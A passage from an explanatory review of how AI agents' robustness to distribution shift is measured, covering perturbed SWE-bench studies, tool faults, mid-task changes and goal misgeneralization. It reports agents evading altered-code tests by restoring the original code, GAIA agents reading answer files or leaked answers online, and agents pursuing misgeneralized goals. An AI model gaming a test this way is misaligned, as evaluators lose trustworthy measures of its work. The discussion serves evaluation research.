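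### How the changes got in the way

Mahmud and colleagues read 20 of the agents' records closely. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for a word from the issue and got a list full of decoys. In another, Kimi saw a test fail near a piece of split text, blamed the failure on that text instead of its own edit, and submitted a wrong fix. A careful programmer would probably have avoided Kimi's mistake, but the decoys would slow down anyone who searched for the same word. Part of the drop may therefore come from added difficulty rather than sensitivity to an unfamiliar form.

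Some agents avoided the test altogether by restoring the original code. MiniMax, for example, searched one project's history, found that the latest update had made the code strange, and restored the earlier version before fixing the issue. Agents did this so often in early trials with many decoys that Mahmud and colleagues limited the number of files containing them. If the agent fixes the issue after restoring the code, the run counts as a success with altered code, even though the agent worked mostly on the original. An agent can therefore appear to tolerate strange code when it is actually good at detecting and removing it. That may be just as valuable to a user, provided the agent doesn't discard changes someone wanted to keep.

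Success rates also don't measure the extra work agents do when the code is altered. On SWE-bench Verified, altering the code raised the cost of successful runs in all eight configurations, by 4.0% to 22.9%. The number of steps rose by at most 9.9%, which means much of the added cost came from agents reading and writing more at each step. On SWE-bench Pro, the four OpenCode configurations cost 8.8% to 12.6% more, while those with mini-SWE agent cost about the same as on the original code.

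Unusually, Claude Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE agent took about 20% fewer steps on SWE-bench Verified when the code was altered, but it wrote more than twice as much per step, and its total cost rose by 4%. Someone who counted only steps would have concluded that the altered code made its work easier.

### Renaming a whole project

A September 2026 study by Chen and colleagues found much larger drops. They made four kinds of change, separately and together: rewording the issue; renaming the project's own files, functions and variables; reordering the definitions within files; and rewriting the code near the fix without changing what it did. A layer of software between the agent and the project handled the renaming. If the agent asked for a class called LedgerSuite, for example, the layer translated this into the real name, QuerySet, before running the command.

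| Model | Original | All four changes | Drop | Drop from renaming alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 points | 6.0 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 points | 7.4 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 points | 6.4 points |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 points | Not tested |

All these agents used mini-SWE agent, the scaffold with which scores on SWE-bench Verified fell by an average of only 1.3 points in the earlier study. The difference is probably mainly due to the renaming. Mahmud and colleagues renamed only some local variables, and only in some of the altered versions. Chen and colleagues renamed almost everything that belonged to the project, including the folders an agent uses to find its way around. Chen and colleagues' reordering and rewriting are closer to the earlier changes and lowered scores by between 0.8 and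 3.4 points each, so the two studies roughly agree on similar kinds of change.

The choice of issues also helps explain the 14.4-point figure. Chen and colleagues tested Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite only on the 300 issues with the strongest evidence of leakage. If familiarity helps agents, removing it should hurt performance most on these issues, so the result isn't comparable with the other three.

The two studies used the same scaffold, but they also differed in their models and sets of issues. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4-mini solved fewer than half of the original issues, while the agents in mini-SWE agent solved 89% of a smaller set that Mahmud and colleagues had picked for being solvable. We therefore can't tell from these studies how much of the difference is due to the models.

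Chen and colleagues interpret the drops as evidence that agents rely on remembered names. A model with no memory of the project might also do worse with the new names, because they no longer describe what the code does. Anyone who knows the word "query" can guess that "QuerySet" is a set of database queries, even without having seen the project, whereas "LedgerSuite" suggests accounting.

To separate the two explanations, Chen and colleagues applied all four changes to 110 issues newer than GPT-5.4-mini. If uninformative names were the problem, the model should have done worse on these too, but its success rate was 17.27% with both the original and the altered code. Comparing familiar and unfamiliar issues is a good design, and the result favours memory as the explanation. However, GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its successes on SWE-bench Verified, and a quarter of 17% is only about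 4 points. The test could easily have missed a loss of that size, because the difference between two success rates measured on 110 issues has a margin of error of about 10 points if the runs are independent.

The extra work was also much greater than in the earlier study. DeepSeek-v4-Flash went from an average of 46 actions per issue to 100, and read about three and a half times as much text. In the two agents that Chen and colleagues analysed, over 80% of the added actions were for exploring the project rather than editing or testing. On one issue, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 and produced the same fix. DeepSeek-v4-Flash had the smallest drop and explored the most thoroughly, which suggests that agents can make up for unfamiliar names with extra work. Under a strict limit on cost or on the number of actions, agents that need this extra work could fail, and the drop would then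 depend on the limit as well as on the agent.

### Faults, altered tools and reworded requests

Code is only one part of an agent's surroundings. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks that depend more on tools and conversation. GAIA consists of questions that may require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning, and the study used 165 of them. In τ-bench, the agent handles requests from airline customers, and the study used the 26 tasks without known errors. The researchers made three kinds of change:

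- They made tools fail with a probability of 20%, for instance by timing out.
- They altered the tools' interfaces, for instance by renaming parameters.
- They had a language model reword each request in five ways.

Each robustness score is a retention ratio capped at 1. Besides biasing scores downward, the cap hides the size of any improvement. If an agent starts at 62.8% and has a score of 0.91, its accuracy after the change was about 57%. If the score is 1.00, the accuracy could have been 62.8% or anything higher. A reader therefore can't calculate the gap for an agent that scores 1.00, or tell whether two such agents responded in the same way.

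Princeton's *Benchmark* page gives current scores for GAIA, and its *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* pages give them for the airline tasks.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy before the change | Tool faults | Altered interface | Reworded request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, GAIA | 33.2% | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.5, GAIA | 62.8% | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
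| GPT-5.2, τ-bench | 60.3% | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 79.5% | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

The newer model is more accurate on both benchmarks and handles reworded requests better. Its score of 0.92 for altered interfaces in τ-bench corresponds to a loss of about 6 points, or less than two of the 26 tasks.

GPT-5.2 lost more than a third of its successes on GAIA when tools failed, and apparently none on τ-bench. The kind of task may explain the difference, since web searches offer many chances for a tool to fail, but the two benchmarks also use different scaffolds. In GAIA, the model alternates between reasoning and acting in a loop, whereas the τ-bench scaffold gives it a list of tools and processes its calls. Rabanser and colleagues used only one scaffold per benchmark and acknowledge that others could produce very different results. The study by Mahmud and colleagues gives some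 reason to take that possibility seriously.

Most agents get the maximum score for faults and altered interfaces. On GAIA, after rounding, ten of the 15 score 1.00 for faults and eight for altered interfaces. Scores vary much more for reworded requests, from 0.66 to 1.00. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents tolerate a broken tool better than a new phrasing. One possible reason is that a broken tool usually produces an error message, after which the agent can try again. A rewording produces no error message, and if it accidentally leaves out a detail, the agent may answer a slightly different question from the one in the answer key.

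The scaffold can also distort these scores by exposing the answers. A Princeton team found that agents on GAIA could open a file containing the correct answer, recognise the benchmark from folder names, or go straight to websites that had copied the questions and answers. Rewording a question hardly affects an agent that looks up the answer, so these leaks can raise the robustness score as well as the accuracy. The team closed all three routes before publishing the current results.

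### Conditions that change during the task

*SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) changes the conditions while the agent is working, whereas all the tests above change them before it starts. A colleague might edit the same code, a tool might start to require a different format, or the user might revise the goal. The benchmark has 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 kinds of change, and each change can occur at nine points in the task.

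Huang and colleagues save the agent's work at the chosen point and continue from it twice, with the same files and history each time. The update arrives only in the Shifted continuation, and nothing changes in the Clean one. Comparing two separate runs would be misleading, since they might already differ before the update. The table gives results for seven of the 17 systems they tested.

| System | Clean success | Shifted success | Drop | Share of Clean successes that also succeed when Shifted |
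|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 24.8% | 42.6 points | 30.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.0% | 18.3% | 43.7 points | 26.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.8% | 16.1% | 37.7 points | 26.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.2% | 12.6% | 33.7 points | 23.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 31.4% | 12.1% | 19.3 points | 25.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 20.5% | 8.0% | 12.5 points | 34.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 10.7% | 4.1% | 6.6 points | 15.0% |

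Every system did worse after a change, including the strongest current ones. The better systems dropped more points mainly because they started with higher scores. Qwen3-Coder-Next had the smallest drop in the table but kept the smallest share of its successes.

GPT-6 Astra keeps 30% of its Clean successes, but it would not keep all of them even without the update, because a second Clean continuation from the same point might fail by chance. If its success were entirely a matter of luck, it would keep only about 67% in such a repeat run. Some luck is probably involved, because in about 4% of cases it succeeded in the Shifted continuation after failing in the Clean one. Running the Clean continuation twice would measure this chance loss for each system, and only the loss beyond it is due to the update.

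A larger reservation is that the scoring changes with the update. In the Clean continuation, the agent has to meet the original requirements. In the Shifted one, it has to meet the current requirements and may also have to preserve a colleague's work or recheck facts. Missing any of these requirements means failing the task. In one scenario, GPT-5.6 Sol passed all 39 original tests but failed because it had removed a feature that a colleague had just added. That is a real mistake, but the extra requirements usually make the Shifted task harder. The 43-point drop for GPT-6 Astra therefore isn't comparable with the few points that agents lost after semantics-preserving changes, which left the correct solution and the scoring the same.

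To help separate the two causes, researchers could add a control in which the agent gets the updated project and requirements from the start and is scored by the same rules. If it did well, the difficulty would be in noticing and adapting to the change. If it did almost as badly as when the change came partway through, most of the drop would be due to the updated task being harder.

None of the 17 systems succeeded in both continuations of any scenario in which a tool or its permissions changed, or in which the agent had to replace out-of-date evidence. These scenarios may expose a weakness common to all current agents, but because every system scored zero, the results can't show which design copes better. Other changes were much easier. When a user edited the code, Kimi-K3 achieved a paired success rate of 63.5%, slightly above Claude Fable 5.1's 60.8%, although Kimi-K3 was far behind overall.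 This rate mostly counts scenarios solved in both continuations, with some credit for work finished before the change.

GPT-6 Astra's paired success rate was about 20 points lower when changes came late in the task than when they came early, while Kimi-K2.6's was 2 points higher. A schedule sets the timing of these changes regardless of how close the agent is to finishing, so different systems may have done very different amounts of work by the same position.

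Each system tested is again a model paired with an app. Huang and colleagues ran the GPT models in OpenAI's Codex app and the Claude models in Anthropic's Claude Code app. The 6-point difference in Shifted success between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 may therefore come from the models, the apps or both. This hardly matters to someone choosing between the two products, but it does matter to someone asking whether a model is robust.

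### Low scores without a starting point

SWE-Shift at least provides a matched score for each system without the change. Without such a score, agents' low results in GauntletBench's unfamiliar environments do not measure an OOD gap. An agent that succeeds in 20% of tasks in an unfamiliar environment has a gap of 65 points if it succeeds in 85% of comparable tasks in a familiar one. If it succeeds in only 22% of the familiar tasks, the gap is 2 points, and the agent is bad at this kind of task in either environment.

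The agent's score on another benchmark can't replace a missing in-distribution (ID) score, because the tasks there may be easier or the scoring more lenient. A matched ID score needs the same kind of task, the same scoring rules and the same scaffold, in an environment that the agent is known to have trained in or that is at least likely to be familiar to it. Without one, a low score in a new environment is still useful to someone who plans to use the agent there, but it doesn't show how much the agent's performance dropped.

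### Training the same model in two ways

Researchers who train an agent themselves know at least the last stage of its training, so they can design a test that differs from it. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this for tool use in a setting they call OpenAgent. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, in two ways. One version learned to copy recorded solutions through supervised fine-tuning, and the other learned through reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers and a correct format. Both trained on simple tasks, such as looking up places and doing calculations, until they stopped improving and succeeded almost every time under familiar conditions.

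Lv and colleagues then introduced four kinds of shift and made sure that none of the test variations had appeared in this training.

| What shifts | Example |
|---|---|
| The user's request | The request is vague, or hidden among irrelevant details. |
| The tools | A tool has a meaningless name such as Tool_2A3D, so the agent has to read its description. |
| What the tools return | A result arrives as a table instead of the usual format, or the tool returns nothing. |
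| The whole domain | Requests, tools and results all change, but the same plan of reasoning still works. |

Some of these changes alter the meaning of the task. In one test, a tool that used to multiply a number by 0.5 now multiplies it by 0.1, and its description is updated to match. An agent that still assumes 0.5 has remembered the old rule instead of reading the new one. In another test, a familiar tool keeps its name, but its description now forbids using it.

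Lv and colleagues report that both versions did worse after the shifts. The supervised version relied on familiar names and tended to repeat the sequences of steps it had copied. The version trained by reinforcement learning relied more on the meaning of the tools' descriptions, but it was poor at recognising when a task had become impossible. They attribute this weakness to its rewards, which pushed it to always try to produce an answer. The explanation makes sense, since an agent that is never rewarded for refusing has no incentive to learn when to refuse.

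The two versions shared a network architecture, as MAML and Reptile did, so the architecture can't explain the difference in their failures. A commercial agent that has trouble when a tool is renamed may have a poor scaffold, but it may also have learned by copying solutions in which the tool always had the same name.

Lv and colleagues also propose improving supervised training by adding unusual tool results and noisy names to the recorded solutions, and they report that this makes the agent more robust. That is a good reason for developers to do it, but it complicates the measurement in the same way as giving an agent examples of the withheld household tasks. The added noise makes the training more like the test, so the gap may shrink partly because the shift is smaller. Testing the agent on a kind of disturbance missing from the new training would show whether it has learned to cope with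 disturbances in general or only with the kinds it practised.

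## Does a small gap show that an agent is robust?

Someone who calls an agent robust because its success rate fell only slightly after a shift is relying on more than two success rates. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The shifted test represents the conditions the agent will meet.
2. Success in the test measures the competence the designer intended.
3. The average drop in success is the drop that matters.
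4. Nothing hides the cost of the shift.

If all four are true, an agent with high ID accuracy and a small OOD gap is robust to the shifts it will meet. The argument requires high ID accuracy because an agent that guesses has no gap. The conclusion covers only distribution shift. Phua's self-model agents withstood internal noise well, although high confidence scores like theirs were associated with larger gaps.

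### The test and the conditions of use

Test results are most likely to carry over to actual use when the test cases come from the place where the agent will be used. If a company draws its test rooms at random from the buildings where its agent will work, average success in the test estimates average success at work, even if nobody knows how those rooms differ from the training rooms. In most published tests, however, a researcher picks one shift, such as larger rooms, and hopes that the result carries over to other shifts.

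Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, show how much can depend on that choice. They trained two agents to pick up a reward in a square room, one with the reward placed anywhere in the room and the other with it only in the southern quarter. In a test with the reward in the south, the agents succeeded 98.8% and 96.5% of the time, so an analyst could easily conclude that both had learned the task. Déletang and colleagues then took starting positions from the same test, moved the reward, and let the agents continue.

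| Position of the reward | Agent trained on the whole room | Agent trained on the south |
|---|---|---|
| South | 98.8% | 98.6% |
| West | 98.8% | 71.1% |
| East | 98.7% | 50.7% |
| North | 98.5% | 23.0% |

The second agent's OOD gap is about 28, 48 or 76 points, depending on whether the shifted test puts the reward in the west, east or north. A test with repainted walls and the reward still in the south might have shown almost no gap.

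Another of their experiments compares an agent that has an LSTM memory with one that has no memory. At the start of a wide corridor, a patch of grass or sand shows the agent whether the reward is on the left or the right at the far end. Both agents found the reward at least 97% of the time. The agent without a memory walked along the wall on the reward's side, so its position recorded which side the reward was on. When the researchers pushed each agent across to the opposite wall, the LSTM agent still succeeded 99.6% of the time. The agent without a memory succeeded 10.7% of the time after grass and 0.4% after sand, far worse than guessing, because it followed the wall it had been pushed to.

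Déletang and colleagues recommend dividing the range of conditions into parts, estimating the agent's success in each, and dividing further where it does badly. Because each intervention changes one thing, a failure also helps identify its cause. But researchers have to think of the right intervention first. They pushed the agents in this study because they suspected that the wall mattered, and they acknowledge that finding the feature an agent relies on can be much harder than discovering that something is wrong. Conditions are easy to divide in a square room, which has four obvious quarters, but nobody can list all the ways in which websites differ. For an agent that browses the web, a small gap is therefore good evidence only about shifts similar to those in the test.

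### Success and the intended competence

A success rate measures how often the agent does what the designer asked for. If the agent was supposed to reach the exit and didn't, the user may not care whether it got lost or pursued a different goal. This is a reasonable defence of the second premise, as long as the test distinguishes the intended goal from other goals the agent may have learned.

A small gap often doesn't show that an agent is robust. An agent that was meant to open chests but learned to collect keys for their own sake will do well in larger rooms if chests still outnumber keys, so its gap will be small and its wrong goal will go unnoticed. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity, meaning that two goals produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax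 Regret* separates levels where pursuing the wrong goal reduces the agent's reward from levels where it doesn't. In one environment, a mouse has to find cheese that is nearly always in the top left corner of a maze. Mice trained in the ordinary way did well when the cheese was in the corner, but went there even when it wasn't. Preventing this required placing the cheese elsewhere in about 10% of training levels. A shifted test that only enlarged the maze, leaving the cheese in the corner, would have missed the problem.

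Even when a test separates the goals, the success rate doesn't show how the agent failed. In CoinRun with the coin moved, Langosco and colleagues distinguish an agent that dies or gets stuck from one that misses the coin and reaches the end of the level. An agent heading for the end may also run into the coin by accident, which counts as a success. To estimate how often this happens, they calculated how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Their agent missed the visible coin less often than it would have missed an invisible one, so it had probably learned something about coins.

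An agent that pursues the wrong goal can do worse than an incompetent one. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order and had trained beside an expert that knew the order. When they replaced the expert with a bot that used a wrong order, the agent followed the bot and kept losing points, even though it could observe the losses. Acting at random would usually have earned 0 or 1 points. If success means completing the correct order, following the bot and acting at random will both usually score zero.

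The difference also matters for comparing architectures. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of its world. Improving that model should reduce mistakes, but if the agent has learned the wrong goal, it will also pursue that goal more effectively. A better planning module could therefore lower the success rate after a shift, and a researcher looking only at the gap would conclude that the module had made the agent less capable.

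The goal an agent learns depends on its training as well as its network. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents with the same kind of network to reach coloured shapes in mazes. Most learned to seek one object in the first stage of training and another in the second. Brown and Young then tested the agents on 276 pairs of objects and gave each object a score based on some of an agent's choices. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would favour in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, so the agents' choices were largely consistent. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, and reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably. Two agents with the same architecture and two training tasks could therefore have different gaps.

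Brown and Young found that shape usually influenced the agents more than colour. But an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to reach a yellow line favoured colour, choosing a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. It is therefore hard to predict which goal an agent has learned without testing the agent.

Researchers can defend the second premise by recording how each episode ends. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* reports an agent's actual reward alongside the reward it would have earned under the suspected wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require researchers to suspect a particular wrong goal. It uses an agent's path to estimate the probability that the agent was pursuing some goal rather than following a fixed rule with no goal. In a small grid world, this probability was 99.99% for an agent that walked to the wrong place and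 7% for one that got stuck. But the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

### Finishing a task without knowing the environment

An agent can also succeed at the right task while learning little about its surroundings. In *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) introduce Task2Quiz, a method for comparing an agent's task success with its knowledge of its surroundings. They built 30 text-based worlds with rooms, containers and locks, and had language-model agents carry out 224 tasks in them. The agents then answered 1,967 questions about, for example, where an object was, which rooms were connected, and which key fitted a lock. The three open models in the table (all except GPT-5.1) could consult a full record of their actions.

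| Model | Tasks completed | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68.8% | 50.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.8% | 54.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | 61.2% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.4% | 58.6% |

The model that completed the most tasks answered the fewest questions correctly, and the one that completed the fewest answered the most. Liu and colleagues conclude that task success is a poor proxy for understanding the environment. They attribute much of the poor understanding to a lack of exploration, because the agents did worst on questions they could answer only by interacting with objects, such as trying to open a box to find out whether it was locked.

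However, the scoring may exaggerate the reversal. Liu and colleagues mark a question as unanswerable for any agent that never went where it could have learned the answer. An agent that fails many tasks probably sees less of the world, so more of its questions will be unanswerable, and unanswerable questions may be easier to get right. The models therefore took somewhat different quizzes, which could account for part of Qwen3-32B's lead.

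Knowledge of a world seems likely to help an agent when that world changes. If someone locks a door, an agent that knows how the rooms connect can find another route, while one that has only memorised a route can't. But Liu and colleagues did not change the worlds and retest the agents, so their results don't show whether agents with better quiz scores have smaller OOD gaps.

### Average and worst case

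Suppose large rooms come in ten equally common kinds, and agents D and E both succeed in 90% of small rooms. D succeeds in 81% of large rooms of each kind. E succeeds in 90% of large rooms of each of nine kinds but always fails in the tenth kind, which has two locked doors. Both average 81% in large rooms, so both have a gap of 9 points.

If an owner sends the agent into all ten kinds of room and loses the same amount with every failure, the third premise is true, and D and E are equally good. E is useless to an owner whose rooms all have two locked doors. Retrying also helps D much more than E. If attempts are independent, D will succeed within three attempts in 99% of large rooms, whereas E can't exceed 90% however often it tries. But E's weakness is easier to manage once somebody has found it, because the owner can keep E out of rooms with two locked doors.

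An alternative to the average is the lowest success rate over the ten kinds of room, which is 81% for D and zero for E. This is much less stable than the average. With ten episodes of each kind, D's lowest measured rate will average about 61%, because the lowest of ten noisy results is usually an unlucky one. Testing more kinds of room will make D look even worse, even if D itself is unchanged.

The lowest success rate also penalises agents for rooms that no agent could solve. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* avoids this by using regret, which is the best achievable result in a level minus the agent's result, so an impossible room has a regret of zero. The paper proves that an agent whose worst-case regret is almost as low as possible will do almost as well as possible under any shift within the range of levels considered. However, the best achievable result is hard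 to estimate. In the task with keys and chests, one training method that searched for levels with high regret relied on poor estimates of the best result and did worse than ordinary training.

Even an exact measurement of the worst case covers only the conditions that researchers have observed. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021) show this in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization Analysis via Influence Function*, using classifiers of coloured digits. The task is to tell low digits from high ones, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a classifier that relies on shape can be right only 75% of the time. Colour also matches the label, but how often it does so varies between sets of pictures. If it matches 90% of the time in one observed set and 80% in another, a classifier that relies on colour has a worst observed accuracy of 80% and looks better than one that relies on shape. In a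 new set where colour matches only 10% of the time, the colour classifier's accuracy falls to 10%, while the shape classifier's stays at 75%.

Ye and colleagues found this reversal in trained networks. They used three sets of pictures, training on two at a time and testing on the third. On every held-out set, ordinary training did better than a method designed to ignore features whose meaning changes between sets. But that method had higher worst-case accuracy across all possible sets, including those not observed.

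This reversal does not always happen. In another experiment, Ye and colleagues compared four training methods on four collections of ordinary photographs, one of which they withheld from training. The methods ranked in the same order by accuracy on the three familiar collections as by accuracy on the withheld one. Results are most likely to mislead when a shortcut works in every condition the researchers have seen but fails in one they haven't. Ye and colleagues tested only classifiers, but agents can learn such shortcuts too, as the one that followed the wall did.

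### Costs that a success rate leaves out

The fourth premise is most plausible when an agent works under a strict limit, because wasted effort then causes failures and lowers the success rate. Under a generous limit, an agent can waste effort and still succeed. Déletang and colleagues trained an agent only in rooms where a closed door stood between it and the reward. When they tested it in rooms with the door already open, it still fetched the key before collecting the reward, but the unnecessary trip did not lower its success rate. Coding agents can likewise take many more steps after a shift and still produce a correct fix.

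An agent can show no gap in accuracy and still make its user do unnecessary work. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of sums with two unknown values, in which the model asked for each value before answering. When the sum was 6 + 2, with nothing unknown, Gopher asked "What's 6?" and then gave the correct answer. Counting correct answers would show no gap, although the model had learned to ask at least one question whether or not it needed to.

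The gap also depends on how we count tasks that an agent declines. Suppose that an agent attempts all of 100 small rooms and succeeds in 90. In 100 large rooms, it asks a person for help 50 times, attempts the other 50, and succeeds in 45. Its success rate among attempted rooms is 90% in both cases, so its gap is zero, but this leaves out the person's work. If requests for help count as failures, its success rate in large rooms is 45% and its gap is 45 points, the same as if it had attempted every large room and failed in 55. Yet those two outcomes may not be equally bad. If a request for help counts as one penalty point and a failure as ten, the agent that asks for help gets 100 points in large rooms, and one that attempts them all and fails in 55 gets 550.

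A developer may want an agent to ask for help. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* cites work by Trinh and colleagues (2024) on agents that detect an unfamiliar situation and decide whether to ask an expert for advice, which carries a penalty. A fair comparison of two such agents needs their rates of success, failure and requests for help, and a weight for each.

An agent that adapts can do well on a late test even if it failed badly earlier. Shah and colleagues placed an agent that never stopped learning in a small grid world, where it earned a reward for each tree it chopped down. Trees grew back faster when more of them were standing. As the agent got better at chopping, it usually cut down every tree, then earned almost nothing for a long time before learning to leave enough of them standing. A test at the end would have measured the agent's skill at managing the trees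 but missed the long period of low reward. In a version where trees could not grow back once they were all gone, the agent never recovered.

Someone who can tolerate a period of poor results may reasonably prefer an agent that adapts. However, its final success rate, like MAML's on the renumbered network, is not a zero-shot score. Evaluators need to score the agent both in its first episodes in the new conditions and after it has learned.

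### What to report beside the gap

The gap is still worth reporting because it requires only two sets of scored episodes. A researcher can calculate it for an LSTM agent, an agent with a workspace or a commercial language model in somebody else's scaffold, without knowing how any of them works. The methods that correct the gap's weaknesses all require more. Interventions require a simulator and a good guess about what the agent relies on, and quizzes require a complete record of the facts about the world. Ye and colleagues propose an index of whether a classifier treats its training sets alike, but it requires access to the network's parameters.

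A large gap is also easier to interpret than a small one. If an agent's success rate falls by 40 points under a shift, and a reference agent's results show that the new test is no harder, then the first agent is fragile under that shift. That conclusion doesn't depend on testing the agent under other shifts, whereas inferring general robustness from a small gap requires all four premises.

Most of the missing information is available from the same episodes. A fuller report on agent E might look like this, with hypothetical figures:

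| | Small rooms | Large rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 90% | 81% |
| Ended at the wrong object | 2% | 9% |
| Got stuck or ran out of time | 5% | 4% |
| Asked for help | 3% | 6% |
| Lowest success in any kind of room | 88% | 0% (two locked doors) |
| Steps per success, compared with the shortest route | 1.2 times | 1.9 times |
| Practice in these rooms before the test | Full training | None |

The gap is 9 points, but the table shows that E goes to the wrong object more often in large rooms, takes less direct routes, and can't handle two locked doors. Directness is measured by comparing E's steps with the shortest route, which allows for the greater distances in large rooms.

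Only the separate results for each kind of room are likely to need more episodes. With 100 episodes of one kind, a measured success rate of 81% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Testing ten kinds would take 1,000 episodes. The researcher should then check the lowest result with a fresh set of episodes.
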